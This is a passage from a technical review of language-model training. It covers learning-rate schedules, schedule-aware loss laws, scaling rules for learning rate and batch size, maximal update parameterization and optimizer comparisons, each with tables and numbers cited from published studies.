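With the constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues, the data term at 20 billion tokens is 0.536 nats. Closing a gap of 0.03 nats means reducing this term to 0.506, which takes about 23 percent more tokens. With the more precise beta of 0.2849, the data term is 0.477 nats, and closing the same gap takes 26 percent more tokens. The table uses the more precise beta.

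| Loss gap (nats) | Extra tokens at 2 billion | Extra tokens at 20 billion | Extra tokens at 200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 8% | 16% |
| 0.02 | 8% | 16% | 34% |
| 0.03 | 12% | 26% | 57% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 48% | 121% |

Model size does not enter the calculation, because the formula adds the parameter term and the data term separately. The data term flattens as D grows, so closing the same loss gap takes much more data in a longer run. The constants come from one dataset and one training setup, so the percentages are only rough guides for others.

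### Cosine cycles that outlast the run

Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the number of training steps and varied the length of the cosine cycle, which is the number of steps the learning rate takes to fall from its peak to a tenth of the peak. For each of two run lengths, they tried cycles 1, 1.1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 5 times as long as the run. The loss was clearly worse when the cycle was more than 25 percent longer than the run.

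The shape of the cosine curve determines what each run was missing. The values below leave out the warmup.

| Cycle length / run length | Learning rate at the end, as a share of the peak | Summed learning rate, relative to the matched run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 12% | 1.08 |
| 1.25 | 19% | 1.19 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 1.34 |
| 2 | 55% | 1.52 |
| 5 | 91% | 1.77 |

An overlong cycle keeps the learning rate high, so it meets Kaplan and colleagues' first condition, a large summed learning rate, better than a matched cycle does. The run with the longest cycle had a summed rate 77 percent larger than the matched run's, but it lacked the final decay and reached a worse loss. The harm became clear at about the cycle length where the rate ended at a fifth of its peak. Hoffmann and colleagues similarly report in a footnote that decaying the rate by a factor of 5 is clearly worse than decaying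 it by a factor of 10.

The two experiments are therefore compatible. Kaplan and colleagues compared schedules that decayed to a low rate in different ways and found little difference between them. Hoffmann and colleagues kept the shape of the decay the same but varied how much of it a run had completed when they measured the loss. A researcher can replace a cosine decay with a linear one with little effect on the loss, provided that the decay ends when the run does.

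For their main fits in 2020, Kaplan and colleagues gave nearly all their models the same cosine decay over a fixed number of steps, so to find the loss after less training, they had to read it partway through a long run. Losses read this way are higher than they would be with a decay matched to the shorter training, and, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, they make short training look less effective than it is. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) calculated the size of this mismatch in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. At the compute budgets they studied, the best run never exceeded 10 billion tokens, and by that point a cosine decay over 131 billion tokens has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5 percent. The losses were therefore read from models trained with practically no decay, although adding the decay in Porian, Wortsman and colleagues'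 replication moved the allocation exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57.

In Hoffmann and colleagues' study, all the points on the lower envelope of the training curves came from the last 15 percent of a run, when the learning rate had fallen to about 15 percent of its peak or less.

### Constant rate plus cooldown

Matching the length of the cosine schedule to each training run takes a lot of compute. The learning rate at a given step depends on the run's total length, so a 10-billion-token run and a 20-billion-token run have different learning rates almost from the start. A researcher who wants the final loss for both must train two models from scratch.

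Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, studied an alternative schedule from earlier work that holds the learning rate constant, then lowers it to zero in a short final cooldown, often over the last 10 to 20 percent of the steps. This schedule is also called trapezoidal or warmup-stable-decay. Runs of every length are identical until the cooldown begins, so a researcher can train one long run at a constant rate, save the weights along the way, and start a separate cooldown from each saved copy. Each cooldown produces a model trained with a proper decay, which gives one data point for the fit.

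Measuring one model's loss at 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter with four separate cosine runs uses 70 tokens per parameter in total. With cooldowns over the last tenth of each run, the shared constant phase uses 22.5. The four cooldowns add 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, for a total of 29.5, or 42 percent of the cosine total. Hägele and colleagues made the same estimate for the whole set of Chinchilla models, assuming these token ratios, and got 2.36×10^23 operations instead of 5.59×10^23.

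A cooldown is a useful shortcut only if it reaches the loss that a matched cosine schedule would have reached. In a 210-million-parameter model with a linear cooldown over the last 20 percent of steps, the two losses were almost identical at several run lengths when each schedule used its own best peak learning rate. The best constant rate was about half the best cosine peak. Longer cooldowns brought little further gain. In a run of 200,000 steps, a cooldown of only 10,000 steps nearly matched the cosine when the rate fell as one minus the square root of the elapsed fraction of the cooldown, which drops quickly at first. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens averaged 46.20 on benchmarks with a linear cooldown and 46.26 with a cosine.

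In a small scaling study, Hägele and colleagues trained models of 33 million to 360 million parameters at 10, 20 and 30 tokens per parameter, using both the cooldown and cosine schedules. The two schedules gave nearly the same loss for each model size and training length. Schedules that give the same loss at every model size and token count must also give the same exponents, prefactors and allocation, so the choice of schedule did not matter for any of these within the range tested. That range is narrow, though, with a factor of about 11 in model size and at most a factor of 3 in tokens for any one model.

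The study also tested replacing the cooldown with an average of the weights saved over a window of constant-rate training. Averaging lowered the loss substantially without extra training, but not as far as a cooldown did. If a researcher fitted one scaling law to both averaged and cooled-down models, the averaged models would therefore have higher losses partly because of their schedule.

### How far the rate should fall

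The cosine schedules in most of these experiments end at a tenth of the peak learning rate. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) tested whether the learning rate should decay further. They trained a 610-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter, about 12 billion tokens in total, for each combination of schedule and peak rate. The validation losses at five of the six peak rates were as follows.

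| Peak rate | Constant | Cosine to 10% | Linear to 10% | Cosine to zero | Linear to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0040 | 2.850 | 2.604 | 2.606 | 2.574 | 2.571 |
| 0.0020 | 2.768 | 2.590 | 2.591 | 2.578 | 2.573 |
| 0.0010 | 2.722 | 2.598 | 2.600 | 2.595 | 2.590 |
| 0.0005 | 2.711 | 2.634 | 2.635 | 2.637 | 2.633 |
| 0.00025 | 2.739 | 2.707 | 2.710 | 2.717 | 2.714 |

Switching between cosine and linear schedules with the same end point changed the loss by at most 0.005 nats. Ending at zero instead of a tenth of the peak lowered the loss by about 0.02 nats when each schedule used its best peak rate, and omitting the decay raised it by 0.14 nats. As Kaplan and colleagues' conditions would lead one to expect, the final decay mattered much more than the schedule's path. By the data term of the Chinchilla formula, a reduction of 0.02 nats at this run length is equivalent to training on about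 14 percent more tokens.

At the lowest peak rate the order reverses, and schedules that stop at a tenth of the peak do better than those that decay to zero. This may explain why Hoffmann and colleagues found a tenfold decay slightly better than a decay to zero. Their peak rates were between 0.000125 and 0.0002, lower than any in Bergsma and colleagues' table, although the two studies scaled their rates differently, so the comparison is loose. A test at a single peak rate can thus favour either schedule. Bergsma and colleagues saw this with NanoGPT, a public training program. At its default rate, a tenfold decay did slightly better, and higher rates made training unstable. After they switched to higher numerical precision and raised the rate, decay to zero did better. They suggest using the comparison to check tuning. If a model with more than 100 million parameters does not gain about 1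 percent from decaying to zero at 20 tokens per parameter, its peak rate is probably too low.

Bergsma and colleagues also tested a constant rate with a cooldown over the last 22.5 percent of the run. At 80 tokens per parameter, it beat a linear decay to a tenth of the peak, but a linear decay to zero beat it by 0.84 percent of the loss, or roughly 0.02 nats. This is consistent with the match that Hägele and colleagues reported between cooldown and cosine schedules, because their standard cosine stopped at a tenth. They also found that letting the cosine fall further lowered its loss. The lower loss did not improve the benchmark average of their 1-billion-parameter model, which was slightly lower with the cosine that went to zero, at 45.88 against 46.26.

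*Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) comes closest to holding all of Kaplan and colleagues' conditions fixed. It compares decay curves with the same warmup length, final rate and summed rate. The models were mixtures of experts, which use only part of their parameters for each token. One had 4.7 billion parameters and trained on 128 billion tokens, and the other had 35.7 billion and trained on 500 billion. In both cases, a curve based on the inverse square root of the step number, which falls early and then flattens, gave a final loss about 0.01 nats lower than a cosine. The path of the learning rate therefore has a small effect of its own. By the Chinchilla data term, 0.01 nats would match the gain from about 14 percent more tokens in the shorter run and 21 percent more in the longer one, though constants from such different models may not apply.

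Most of that gain came from the late part of the schedule. When Yu and colleagues gave runs with different early schedules the same late schedule, most of the difference in final loss disappeared. A run can therefore largely recover from an early departure from the best schedule, which helps explain why so many different curves end at nearly the same loss.

Yu and colleagues also found one reason laboratories can rank schedules differently. The effect of a training step depends on the learning rate divided by the size of the weights it changes. With ordinary weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, their size drifts during training. Weight normalization resets their size to a fixed value after every step. Under a cosine schedule, the normalized model ended with a lower loss than the one with weight decay, but under a constant rate with a cooldown it ended with a higher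 loss. When Yu and colleagues matched the ratio of learning rate to weight size at every step, the two loss curves nearly coincided. Experiments with the same reported schedule may therefore have different effective schedules.

### Laws that take the whole schedule as input

The Chinchilla formula describes only the end of a completed run. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, proposed a formula for the loss at any step s under any schedule, for a model of fixed size:

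L(s) = L0 + A × S1^(−alpha) − C × S2

S1 is the summed learning rate, the quantity in Kaplan and colleagues' first condition. If η_i is the rate at step i,

S1 = η_1 + η_2 + … + η_s

S2 is the annealing term, which credits the run for lowering its rate:

S2 = Σ_(i=1..s) Σ_(k=1..i) (η_(k−1) − η_k) × λ^(i−k)

Each cut in the rate, η_(k−1) − η_k, adds to S2 at once and at every later step, with each addition λ times the previous one. Tissue and colleagues set λ to 0.999, so a cut eventually contributes about 1,000 times its own size, most of it within a few thousand steps. They included this delay because the measured loss keeps falling for a while after the rate stops falling. The alpha here describes progress during training, so it corresponds to Chinchilla's beta, not its alpha.

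For a model with 594 million non-embedding parameters and a peak rate of 0.0002, the fitted law was

L = 2.628 + 0.429 × S1^(−0.550) − 0.411 × S2

Tissue and colleagues fitted their loss formula to two training runs of 20,000 steps, one with a constant learning rate and one with a cosine schedule. The fitted formula then predicted the loss curves of other schedules over 60,000 steps with a mean error of about 0.2 percent.

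Under this law, a full decay from 0.0002 to zero brings S2 close to 0.2 and lowers the loss by about 0.08 nats, however long the run. But a cosine decay to zero also halves the summed rate compared with a constant rate, which raises the loss by an amount that depends on the length of the run. The fitted formula, without the warmup, gives the following losses for the constant and cosine schedules.

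| Steps | S1 term, constant | S1 term, cosine | Gain from annealing, cosine | Predicted loss, constant | Predicted loss, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.293 | 0.429 | 0.078 | 2.921 | 2.979 |
| 20,000 | 0.200 | 0.293 | 0.081 | 2.828 | 2.840 |
| 100,000 | 0.083 | 0.121 | 0.082 | 2.711 | 2.667 |

The constant rate does better in short runs but worse in runs longer than about 25,000 steps. Tissue and colleagues saw a constant rate do better than a cosine in some of their own shorter runs. The peak rate here was low and each step covered 4 million tokens, so the summed rate grew slowly per token and the crossover came late, after about 100 billion tokens. In Bergsma and colleagues' table, after only 12 billion tokens, the constant rate is much worse than the cosine at high peak rates but only 0.02 to 0.03 nats worse at the lowest one.

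The law also puts a number on "sufficiently large" in Kaplan and colleagues' first condition. The S1 term is the loss that a larger summed rate could still remove. With the constants above, two schedules whose summed rates differ by a factor of 1.5 end 0.05 nats apart if the smaller sum is 2.7, and less than 0.01 nats apart if it is above 50. Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives a 3-million-parameter model a peak rate of about 0.0012. If the rate averages half the peak over their default 250,000 steps, the sum is about 150. The constants come from another model and apply only loosely here, but this sum is well above the level at which they predict no visible effect from differences in summed rate in the 2020 comparison. Such differences may still matter in a compute-optimal run, which stops much earlier.

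Luo and colleagues tested the role of the summed learning rate more directly. They trained one model at a rate of 0.0003 for 8,000 steps and then lowered the rate abruptly to 0.00009, while a second run stayed at 0.0003. They compared the two runs at points with equal summed rates, so 3,000 steps at the lower rate were matched with 900 at the higher one. The run with the lower rate reached a lower loss, by a gap that grew from zero to about 0.09 nats and then levelled off, so the summed rate does not fully determine the loss. It is a good first approximation, but the correction for decay is large compared with the usual differences between schedules.

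The levelling off followed a power law better than the exponential that Tissue and colleagues' λ implies. Luo and colleagues built this into what they call the multi-power law:

L(t) = L0 + A × (S1(t) + S_W)^(−alpha) − B × Σ_k (η_(k−1) − η_k) × G(η_k^(−gamma) × S_k(t))

G(x) = 1 − (Cx + 1)^(−beta)

S_W is the sum of the learning rates over the warmup, and S1(t) is the sum from the end of the warmup to step t. S_k(t) is the sum from step k to step t, so it measures how much training has followed the cut at step k. As S_k(t) grows, G rises from zero towards one, so the benefit of each cut gradually approaches its full size. B, C, alpha, beta and gamma are fitted constants, unrelated to the constants with the same names in the Chinchilla formula.

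The law was fitted to three runs of at most 24,000 steps, then used to predict the loss curves of new schedules, some of them 72,000 steps long. Its average error was 0.004 to 0.005 nats for models of 25 million to 400 million parameters, compared with 0.005 to 0.007 for Tissue and colleagues' law on the same curves. Accuracy fell slightly as the peak learning rate rose from 0.0003 to 0.0006. Most tests of both laws have therefore used peak rates well below the best ones in Bergsma and colleagues' table.

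Luo and colleagues used the multi-power law, which predicts the loss for any schedule, to search for the schedule with the lowest predicted loss. They found one with a long constant phase followed by a decay to nearly zero, although the law had not been fitted to any schedule of that shape. In real training runs, the new schedule reached a loss more than 0.02 nats lower than a cosine schedule did, and in a 400-million-parameter model it also beat cooldown schedules with a tuned cooldown length. Some of the advantage over the cosine probably comes from a lower final learning rate, since the optimized schedule fell below a twentieth of its peak and a cosine usually stops at a tenth.

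### When the schedule changes an exponent

At a fixed model size, Tissue and colleagues' law implies that two complete schedules share an exponent. In a long run, the annealing gain of a cosine is practically constant, and its summed rate is half that of a constant rate. Its final loss is therefore

L = (L0 − 0.082) + 1.46 × A × S^(−0.550)

where S is the summed rate of a constant run of the same length. Compared with the constant rate, the cosine lowers the apparent irreducible loss by 0.082 nats and raises the prefactor of the data term by 46 percent, but leaves the exponent at 0.550. The "irreducible" loss in a fit thus depends partly on the schedule and is not purely a property of the text.

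Tissue and colleagues compared constant and decayed runs at several model sizes and found that annealing reduced the loss more in larger models. They extended the law by adding a parameter term and multiplying the annealing term by N^gamma, where N is model size and gamma is positive. Omitting the decay therefore raises the final loss of large models more than that of small ones, which makes the fitted curve of loss against N too flat.

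Incomplete decay can also flatten the curve of loss against data. Bergsma and colleagues trained models at different numbers of tokens per parameter and compared linear decay to zero with linear decay to a tenth of the peak. With 111 million parameters and 2 tokens per parameter, decay to zero was worse at every peak rate. At 200 tokens per parameter, it was better by 1.6 percent with the best peak rate for each schedule, and by 2.8 percent at a standard rate that they had tuned on a small model. They argue that early training needs a high rate to move the weights far from their random starting values, while late training needs a low rate to average out the noise in individual updates. Longer runs spend more of their time in the second phase.

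Their results for the 610-million-parameter model allow a rough estimate of the effect on the exponent. At the standard peak learning rate, decaying to a tenth of the peak instead of to zero raised the loss by 0.018 nats at 20 tokens per parameter and by about 0.06 nats, or 2.6 percent, at 200. This increase more than tripled over a range in which the Chinchilla data term would have halved. If the runs that decay to zero follow the Chinchilla formula, with a beta of 0.285, the runs that stop at a tenth would have a beta of only about 0.21 over the same range. That change in beta is much larger than any produced by a plausible drift in aspect ratio.

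This estimate is close to a worst case. It rests on two run lengths, keeps E fixed, and extends to ten times the usual compute-optimal amount of data. It also uses the same peak learning rate for both lengths, and the 111-million-parameter results suggest that retuning the rate removes a good part of the penalty. Studies that do not retune for each length would see roughly the full effect. In Bergsma and colleagues' runs, a model whose learning rate decayed to zero over 80 tokens per parameter had a lower loss than one whose rate decayed to a tenth of its peak over 200, so decaying to zero reduced the tokens needed by at least a factor of 2.5. Converting the loss gap at 200 tokens per parameter with the Chinchilla data term gives a factor of about 2.

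The change in slope is much smaller along the compute-optimal path. Bergsma and colleagues trained four models of 272 million to 2.75 billion parameters with each schedule, at 20 tokens per parameter, and fitted a straight line to log loss against log compute. The slope was about 2.5 percent steeper with decay to zero. Decay to zero lowered the loss by roughly 1 percent at the two largest sizes, and the fitted lines imply a reduction of about 2 percent for a 70-billion-parameter model. If the exponent is near Kaplan and colleagues' 0.050, the difference in slope changes the loss by only about 0.6 percent over the hundredfold range of compute. Each line was fitted to four points without an irreducible term, so the estimated change in slope is much less certain than the finding that decay to zero gave the lower loss.

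## Learning-rate and batch-size sweeps across model sizes

Finding the best learning rate at every model size usually takes too much compute, so most scaling studies tune a few small models and then apply a rule, or use one value throughout. An imperfect choice has little effect on the fitted trend if the loss is nearly flat around the best learning rate, or if every model's learning rate is off by the same factor and the relevant loss term rises by a similar proportion at each size.

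### How flat the optimum is

In *Dobb*, Fong, Yu and Zhang (2026) measured how much results worsen when the learning rate misses its best value and how quickly that best value changes. Dobb is a new optimizer, but the sweep used AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models. AdamW divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size, so every step changes every parameter by roughly the learning rate. It also applies weight decay.

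The sweep covered GPT-2-style models of 62 million to 354 million parameters, in 33 runs at peak rates spaced a factor of √2 apart. Near the minimum, a parabola with the same curvature at every size described the final loss to within the noise:

L = L* + 0.0023 × (j − j*)²

Here j counts steps of a factor of √2 in the learning rate, and L* is the loss at the best rate, j*. A learning rate that is off by a factor of √2 raises the loss by about 0.002 nats, less than the 0.003 nats by which repeated runs typically vary. A rate that is off by a factor of 2 raises it by about 0.009 nats. By the Chinchilla data term, offsetting that increase in a run of 20 billion tokens would take about 7 percent more tokens.

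The best learning rate fell from 0.0042 at 62 million parameters to 0.0031 at 354 million. In the fit, it scales as N^(−0.14), where N is the number of parameters, and the 95 percent interval for the exponent's size is 0.05 to 0.22. Over a hundredfold range of model sizes, the best rate would fall by a factor of 100^0.14, or 1.9, which is 1.86 steps of √2. Using the smallest model's best rate throughout would raise the largest model's loss by about 0.008 nats (0.0023 × 1.86²). Across the exponent's interval, this increase ranges from 0.001 to 0.020 nats.

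A loss penalty of 0.008 nats barely changes the fit. If it falls entirely on the parameter term of a 1-billion-parameter model, and a 10-million-parameter model has no penalty, the fitted alpha drops from 0.339 to 0.334 and the allocation exponent *a* rises from 0.457 to 0.460. Tuning at a model size in the middle of the range would cut the penalty to 0.002 nats at each end. However, the estimate extrapolates from a sixfold range of model sizes to a hundredfold one, and the sweep's exponent is specific to a recipe in which width, depth and data all grew together.

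In a much larger study, *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 3,700 models over grids of learning rate and batch size (the number of tokens averaged in each optimizer step). They also found a flat optimum: for fixed N and D, the loss had a single minimum with a broad, nearly flat region around it. They then compared the settings that various published rules recommend for a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, which they had kept out of their fits. Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives a learning rate of 0.00035, about a fifth of the 0.0016 from Li and colleagues' own rule. The loss with the Kaplan settings was 0.95 percent higher than in the best run in the grid, compared with 0.09 percent higher for the newer rule.

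A learning rate that was off by a factor of nearly five, together with a different batch size, raised the loss by about 1 percent. By Kaplan and colleagues' compute exponent, offsetting that increase would take about 20 percent more compute. The same error can therefore have little effect on a fitted exponent but still change which of two methods looks better.

The grids also help show whether it matters that Kaplan's shape experiments used a learning rate that depended only on N. Li and colleagues separately tuned eight shapes of a 429-million-parameter model, with 8 to 14 layers and widths of 1,280 to 2,048. The best rates lay between 0.00098 and 0.00195, and the widest models did best at the lowest rates. A shared rate in the middle would have been off by at most a factor of √2. The best losses ranged from 2.429 to 2.478, a far wider spread than an error of that size would cause. A rule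 based on size alone is therefore probably good enough for moderate shapes, but this test doesn't show whether it works for a network with 207 layers.

### Fitted rules and their disagreements

DeepSeek LLM (2024), the report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's first large language models, made both settings depend on compute alone. As Li and colleagues list them, the rules are

learning rate = 0.3188 × C^(−0.125)

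batch size = 0.292 × C^0.327

Such a rule cannot distinguish a small model trained for a long time from a large one trained briefly. Li and colleagues separated the two. Their rule, which they call Step Law, comes from models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters and 2 billion to 100 billion tokens:

learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

batch size = 0.58 × D^0.571

*Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the sweeps with models of 0.25 million to 2 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. The same form fitted well, though with different exponents, and the best batch size again depended on D but not on N. The best learning rate scaled as N^(−0.508) × D^0.238 and the best batch size as D^0.931.

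In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) studied models that pass over a small dataset many times. They used Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole rather than entry by entry. Dividing their rule for the product of learning rate and weight decay by their rule for weight decay gives a learning rate proportional to N^(−0.125) × U^(−0.144) × R^(−0.540), where U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of passes.

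The last column of the table gives the factor by which the best rate falls when model size and data both grow a hundredfold.

| Source | Optimizer | Best learning rate | Best batch size | Fall in best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | AdamW | C^(−0.125) | C^0.327 | 3.2 |
| Li and colleagues | AdamW | N^(−0.713) D^0.307 | D^0.571 | 6.5 |
| Romanyukov and colleagues | AdamW | N^(−0.508) D^0.238 | D^0.931 | 3.5 |
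| Fong and colleagues | AdamW | N^(−0.14) | Fixed | 1.9 (data grows more slowly than N) |
| Baron and colleagues | Muon | N^(−0.125) U^(−0.144) R^(−0.540) | Fixed | 3.5 (same number of passes) |

All five rules lower the learning rate when model size and training data grow together, but some lower it faster than others. They also differ in how they adjust the rate for longer training. Step Law raises it as the amount of training data, D, increases, while a 2024 rule by Bjorck and colleagues at Microsoft, which Li and colleagues also list, lowers it as D^(−0.32).

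Batch size and weight decay can explain much of that conflict. Under AdamW, each step shrinks the weights by the learning rate η times the weight-decay coefficient λ. The weights are therefore in effect a running average of the updates from the last 1/(ηλ) steps. As a fraction of the whole run, the averaging window is

τ = B/(η × λ × D)

where B is the batch size in tokens. *Power Lines* (2025) shows that a power law for the best learning rate as a function of D follows from a power law for the best τ as a function of tokens per parameter. Rearranging gives η = B/(λDτ). At a fixed batch size and weight decay, the learning rate alone has to adjust the window, and it falls with D unless the best τ shrinks faster than D grows. If the batch size instead grows as D^0.571, that adds 0.571 to the exponent on D. Bjorck's −0.32 then becomes about 0.25, close to Step Law's 0.307. The two rules may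 thus describe nearly the same optimum under different batch policies. It also follows that a learning-rate rule copied without its batch size and weight decay can be badly wrong.

The best peak learning rate also depends on where the schedule ends. Li and colleagues found that it was lower when the rate decayed to a tenth of its peak instead of to a fixed 0.00001, because a high peak then leaves the final rate too high. Most older rules assume a decay to a tenth of the peak, so a comparison that ends every run at 0.00001 puts them at some disadvantage.

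Another unexplained disagreement is how fast the best learning rate falls as models grow. At 124 million parameters, Step Law predicts a best rate of about 0.0037, close to the 0.0036 that Fong and colleagues measured. At 354 million it predicts 0.0019 against their measured 0.0031, and at 1.56 billion it predicts 0.00075 against their extrapolated 0.0027. Weight decay does not explain the difference, since both studies used 0.1. Fong's fixed batch of about 490,000 tokens does not explain it either. That batch is nearly four times Step Law's recommendation for the smallest model and about right for the largest, which should have made the best rate fall faster than Step Law predicts, but it fell more slowly.

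### When a rule or a fixed value bends the curve

When the optimum is flat, moderate errors in the learning rate have little effect on a study's results, but larger errors can matter. On the tiny models tested by Romanyukov and colleagues, the original Step Law gave a learning rate 2.4 to 6.6 times too high, and in the first twelve combinations of N and D it raised the loss by a median of 3.6 percent. The overshoot shrank from about 5 times at 0.25 million parameters to 3.3 times at 2 million. If a researcher used Step Law for models ranging from these sizes up to 1 billion parameters, the learning-rate error would raise the loss of the small models but not the large ones, making the fitted curve too steep. Romanyukov and colleagues used one random seed throughout, but a fourfold average overshoot is too large for seed noise to explain.

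Training on repeated data gives a more extreme case. Across the model sizes and numbers of passes that Baron and colleagues swept, their rule predicts that the best weight decay for a given dataset varies nearly 28-fold, whereas earlier recipes kept it fixed. A scaling law fitted to runs with those fixed settings predicts that, on 100 million distinct tokens, the loss reaches a minimum of 3.35 nats at about 10^19 operations and then rises with more compute. With the fitted rules and the option of averaging several models' predictions, the loss was 3.27 nats at 10^19 operations and fell below 3.20 at 10^20. Averaging accounts for part of this gain, but the fitted rules still clearly beat fixed settings in a separate test without averaging, at 16 times the compute used for tuning.

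*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) includes batch size in the loss formula by splitting the amount of training data into two variables, the number of steps and the batch size. The fitted law recovers how the optimal batch size grows and also gives scaling laws for runs with a suboptimal batch size.

### Maximal update parameterization

A researcher can use μP instead of fitting a rule for the best learning rate. μP, the parameterization from Dey and colleagues' shape study, is meant to keep one base rate right at every width. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a short derivation.

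When a hidden layer multiplies an input of n numbers, each of size about 1, by an n × n matrix of weights, each output is a sum of n products. At the start of training the weights are random, so positive and negative products largely cancel, and the sum is typically only about √n times the size of a weight. Initial weights with a standard deviation of 1/√n therefore keep the outputs near size 1, whatever the width n.

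A gradient step adds to a layer's weights a matrix built from the inputs the layer has just seen. When a similar input arrives, most of the products between the entries of this update and the input have the same sign. They therefore don't cancel as they do with random initial weights, and their sum grows in proportion to the layer's width n. Adam, on which AdamW is based, makes each entry of the update about as large as the learning rate η, so one step changes each output by about η × n. To keep that change the same at every width, the learning rate of the hidden weight matrices must be proportional to 1/n.

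The embedding table's learning rate stays constant as the width n grows, because looking up a token does not sum over n entries. The output layer's weights start at size 1/n so that predictions do not grow with width once training has aligned the weights with the features. For example, a researcher who tunes a model at width 256 and then moves to width 2,048 divides the hidden layers' rate by 8 and keeps the embedding rate the same. Muon fixes the overall strength of each matrix update, so the rate for square hidden matrices does not need to change with width.

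The μP derivation holds the number of steps and the batch size fixed while width grows, so it covers learning-rate transfer across width only. Depth requires an extension such as CompleteP, and μP has no rule for longer training. Compute-optimal scaling studies break the fixed-steps assumption because they train larger models for longer. Qiu and colleagues tested this case at 20 tokens per parameter. Under μP, a learning rate tuned at width 256 remained nearly optimal up to width 2,048, while under the standard parameterization the best rate fell substantially. They advise against relying on μP's rule over more than a tenfold range of width without fitting a correction.

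The most extensive test suggests that μP may not be necessary. In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained tens of thousands of models with up to 26.8 billion parameters, combining four parameterizations with three optimizers. Learning rates transferred across model sizes under every parameterization once each type of layer had its own scaling rule. With Adam, the standard parameterization performed best, ahead of μP, when the embedding layer's learning rate was constant and the hidden and output layers' rates were proportional to 1/n, where n is the model's width.

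Everett and colleagues trace the difficulty to the step about cancellation. If updates and inputs line up fully, the sum grows as n, and Adam's learning rate for hidden layers must fall as 1/n. With no alignment, the sum grows as √n and the rate can fall as 1/√n. Their measurements during training suggested that the full-alignment assumption is often too cautious. Over a hundredfold range of width, the learning rates from the two rules come to differ by a factor of 10, far outside the flat region that Fong and colleagues measured.

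Everett and colleagues also found that Adam's epsilon, which few people tune, can impose a penalty that depends on model size. Epsilon is a small constant that Adam adds to the gradient size it divides by, to avoid dividing by zero. Gradients shrink as networks widen, and once they are smaller than epsilon, the updates shrink too. A fixed epsilon can therefore leave small models unaffected but slow the training of large ones, which flattens the curve of loss against model size. Their remedy, Adam-atan2, removes epsilon.

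Learning-rate transfer can fail for other optimizers even when the scaling rule is formally correct. Qiu and colleagues trained transformers of width 128 to 4,096 and found that the best learning rate under μP kept rising with width for some optimizers that, like Muon, transform whole matrices. The theory assumes infinite width and a fixed number of steps, so each update matrix has only a few important directions. In real training, the number of directions grows until the width limits it, so an optimizer that fixes the average size of the entries makes each direction weaker as the network widens. Processing each matrix in blocks of fixed size, or directly fixing the strength of its largest direction, mostly restored transfer.

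### Loss curves that collapse

A researcher can also check for consistent tuning without knowing the best rate at each size. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) compares whole loss curves after rescaling each model's compute and loss to equal 1 at the end of training. The rescaled curves of compute-optimal models of different sizes nearly coincided. With a decaying learning rate, the differences between sizes were smaller than those between runs of the same model with different random seeds. The curves stopped matching when the hyperparameters scaled badly with model size.

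The Chinchilla formula shows why a collapse is plausible. At the compute-optimal point, the parameter and data terms are in the same ratio at every budget. After a fraction x of the tokens, and leaving aside the effect of the schedule, the loss above E relative to its final value is

(beta + alpha × x^(−beta)) / (alpha + beta)

With the precise Chinchilla exponents, a model's loss above E, the irreducible loss, should be about 12 percent higher halfway through training than at the end, regardless of model size. A learning rate that suits small models but not large ones would change the shape of only some of the loss curves.

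By the same algebra, a flaw that raises the data term by the same percentage in every model would shift all the curves together, and they would still collapse almost as well. A collapse is therefore better evidence of consistent tuning than of good tuning, though consistent tuning is enough to estimate an exponent.

### Optimizer comparisons

Tuning can strongly affect whether a new optimizer appears to beat AdamW when the true difference between them is small. These comparisons usually report a speedup, the factor by which AdamW would need more tokens or compute to reach the same loss. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) examined ten alternatives to AdamW in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, many with previously reported speedups of 1.4 to 2. They repeatedly tuned each optimizer's settings one at a time until no change helped, using models of 130 million to 520 million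 parameters and one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data.

Much of the claimed advantage of alternative optimizers came from comparing them with poorly tuned AdamW baselines. Several earlier papers had used the AdamW settings from GPT-3, and in a 100-million-parameter model, raising the learning rate alone made that baseline up to twice as fast. No alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW. Using the same settings for every optimizer was also unfair, because Lion, one of the alternatives, did best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW did best with about 0.1.

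For Muon, the speedup also shrank with size, to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. A law fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. This suggests a difference in exponents, but Wen and colleagues extrapolated Muon's settings at 1.2 billion parameters from smaller models instead of tuning them at that size, and they checked the extrapolation with a full sweep only for AdamW.

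Qiu and colleagues argue that such advantages fade because hyperparameters are transferred poorly between model sizes. They trained models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters in the shapes Wen and colleagues used, scaling the learning rate by μP and the weight decay as 1/width. With this scaling, Muon and two related optimizers, SOAP and Shampoo, kept a speedup of about 1.4 at every size. With the same learning rate and weight decay at every size, the advantage rapidly disappeared. When they scaled Muon's learning rate as 1/width, which is right for AdamW but not for Muon, its speedup fell below 1.1 at the largest size.

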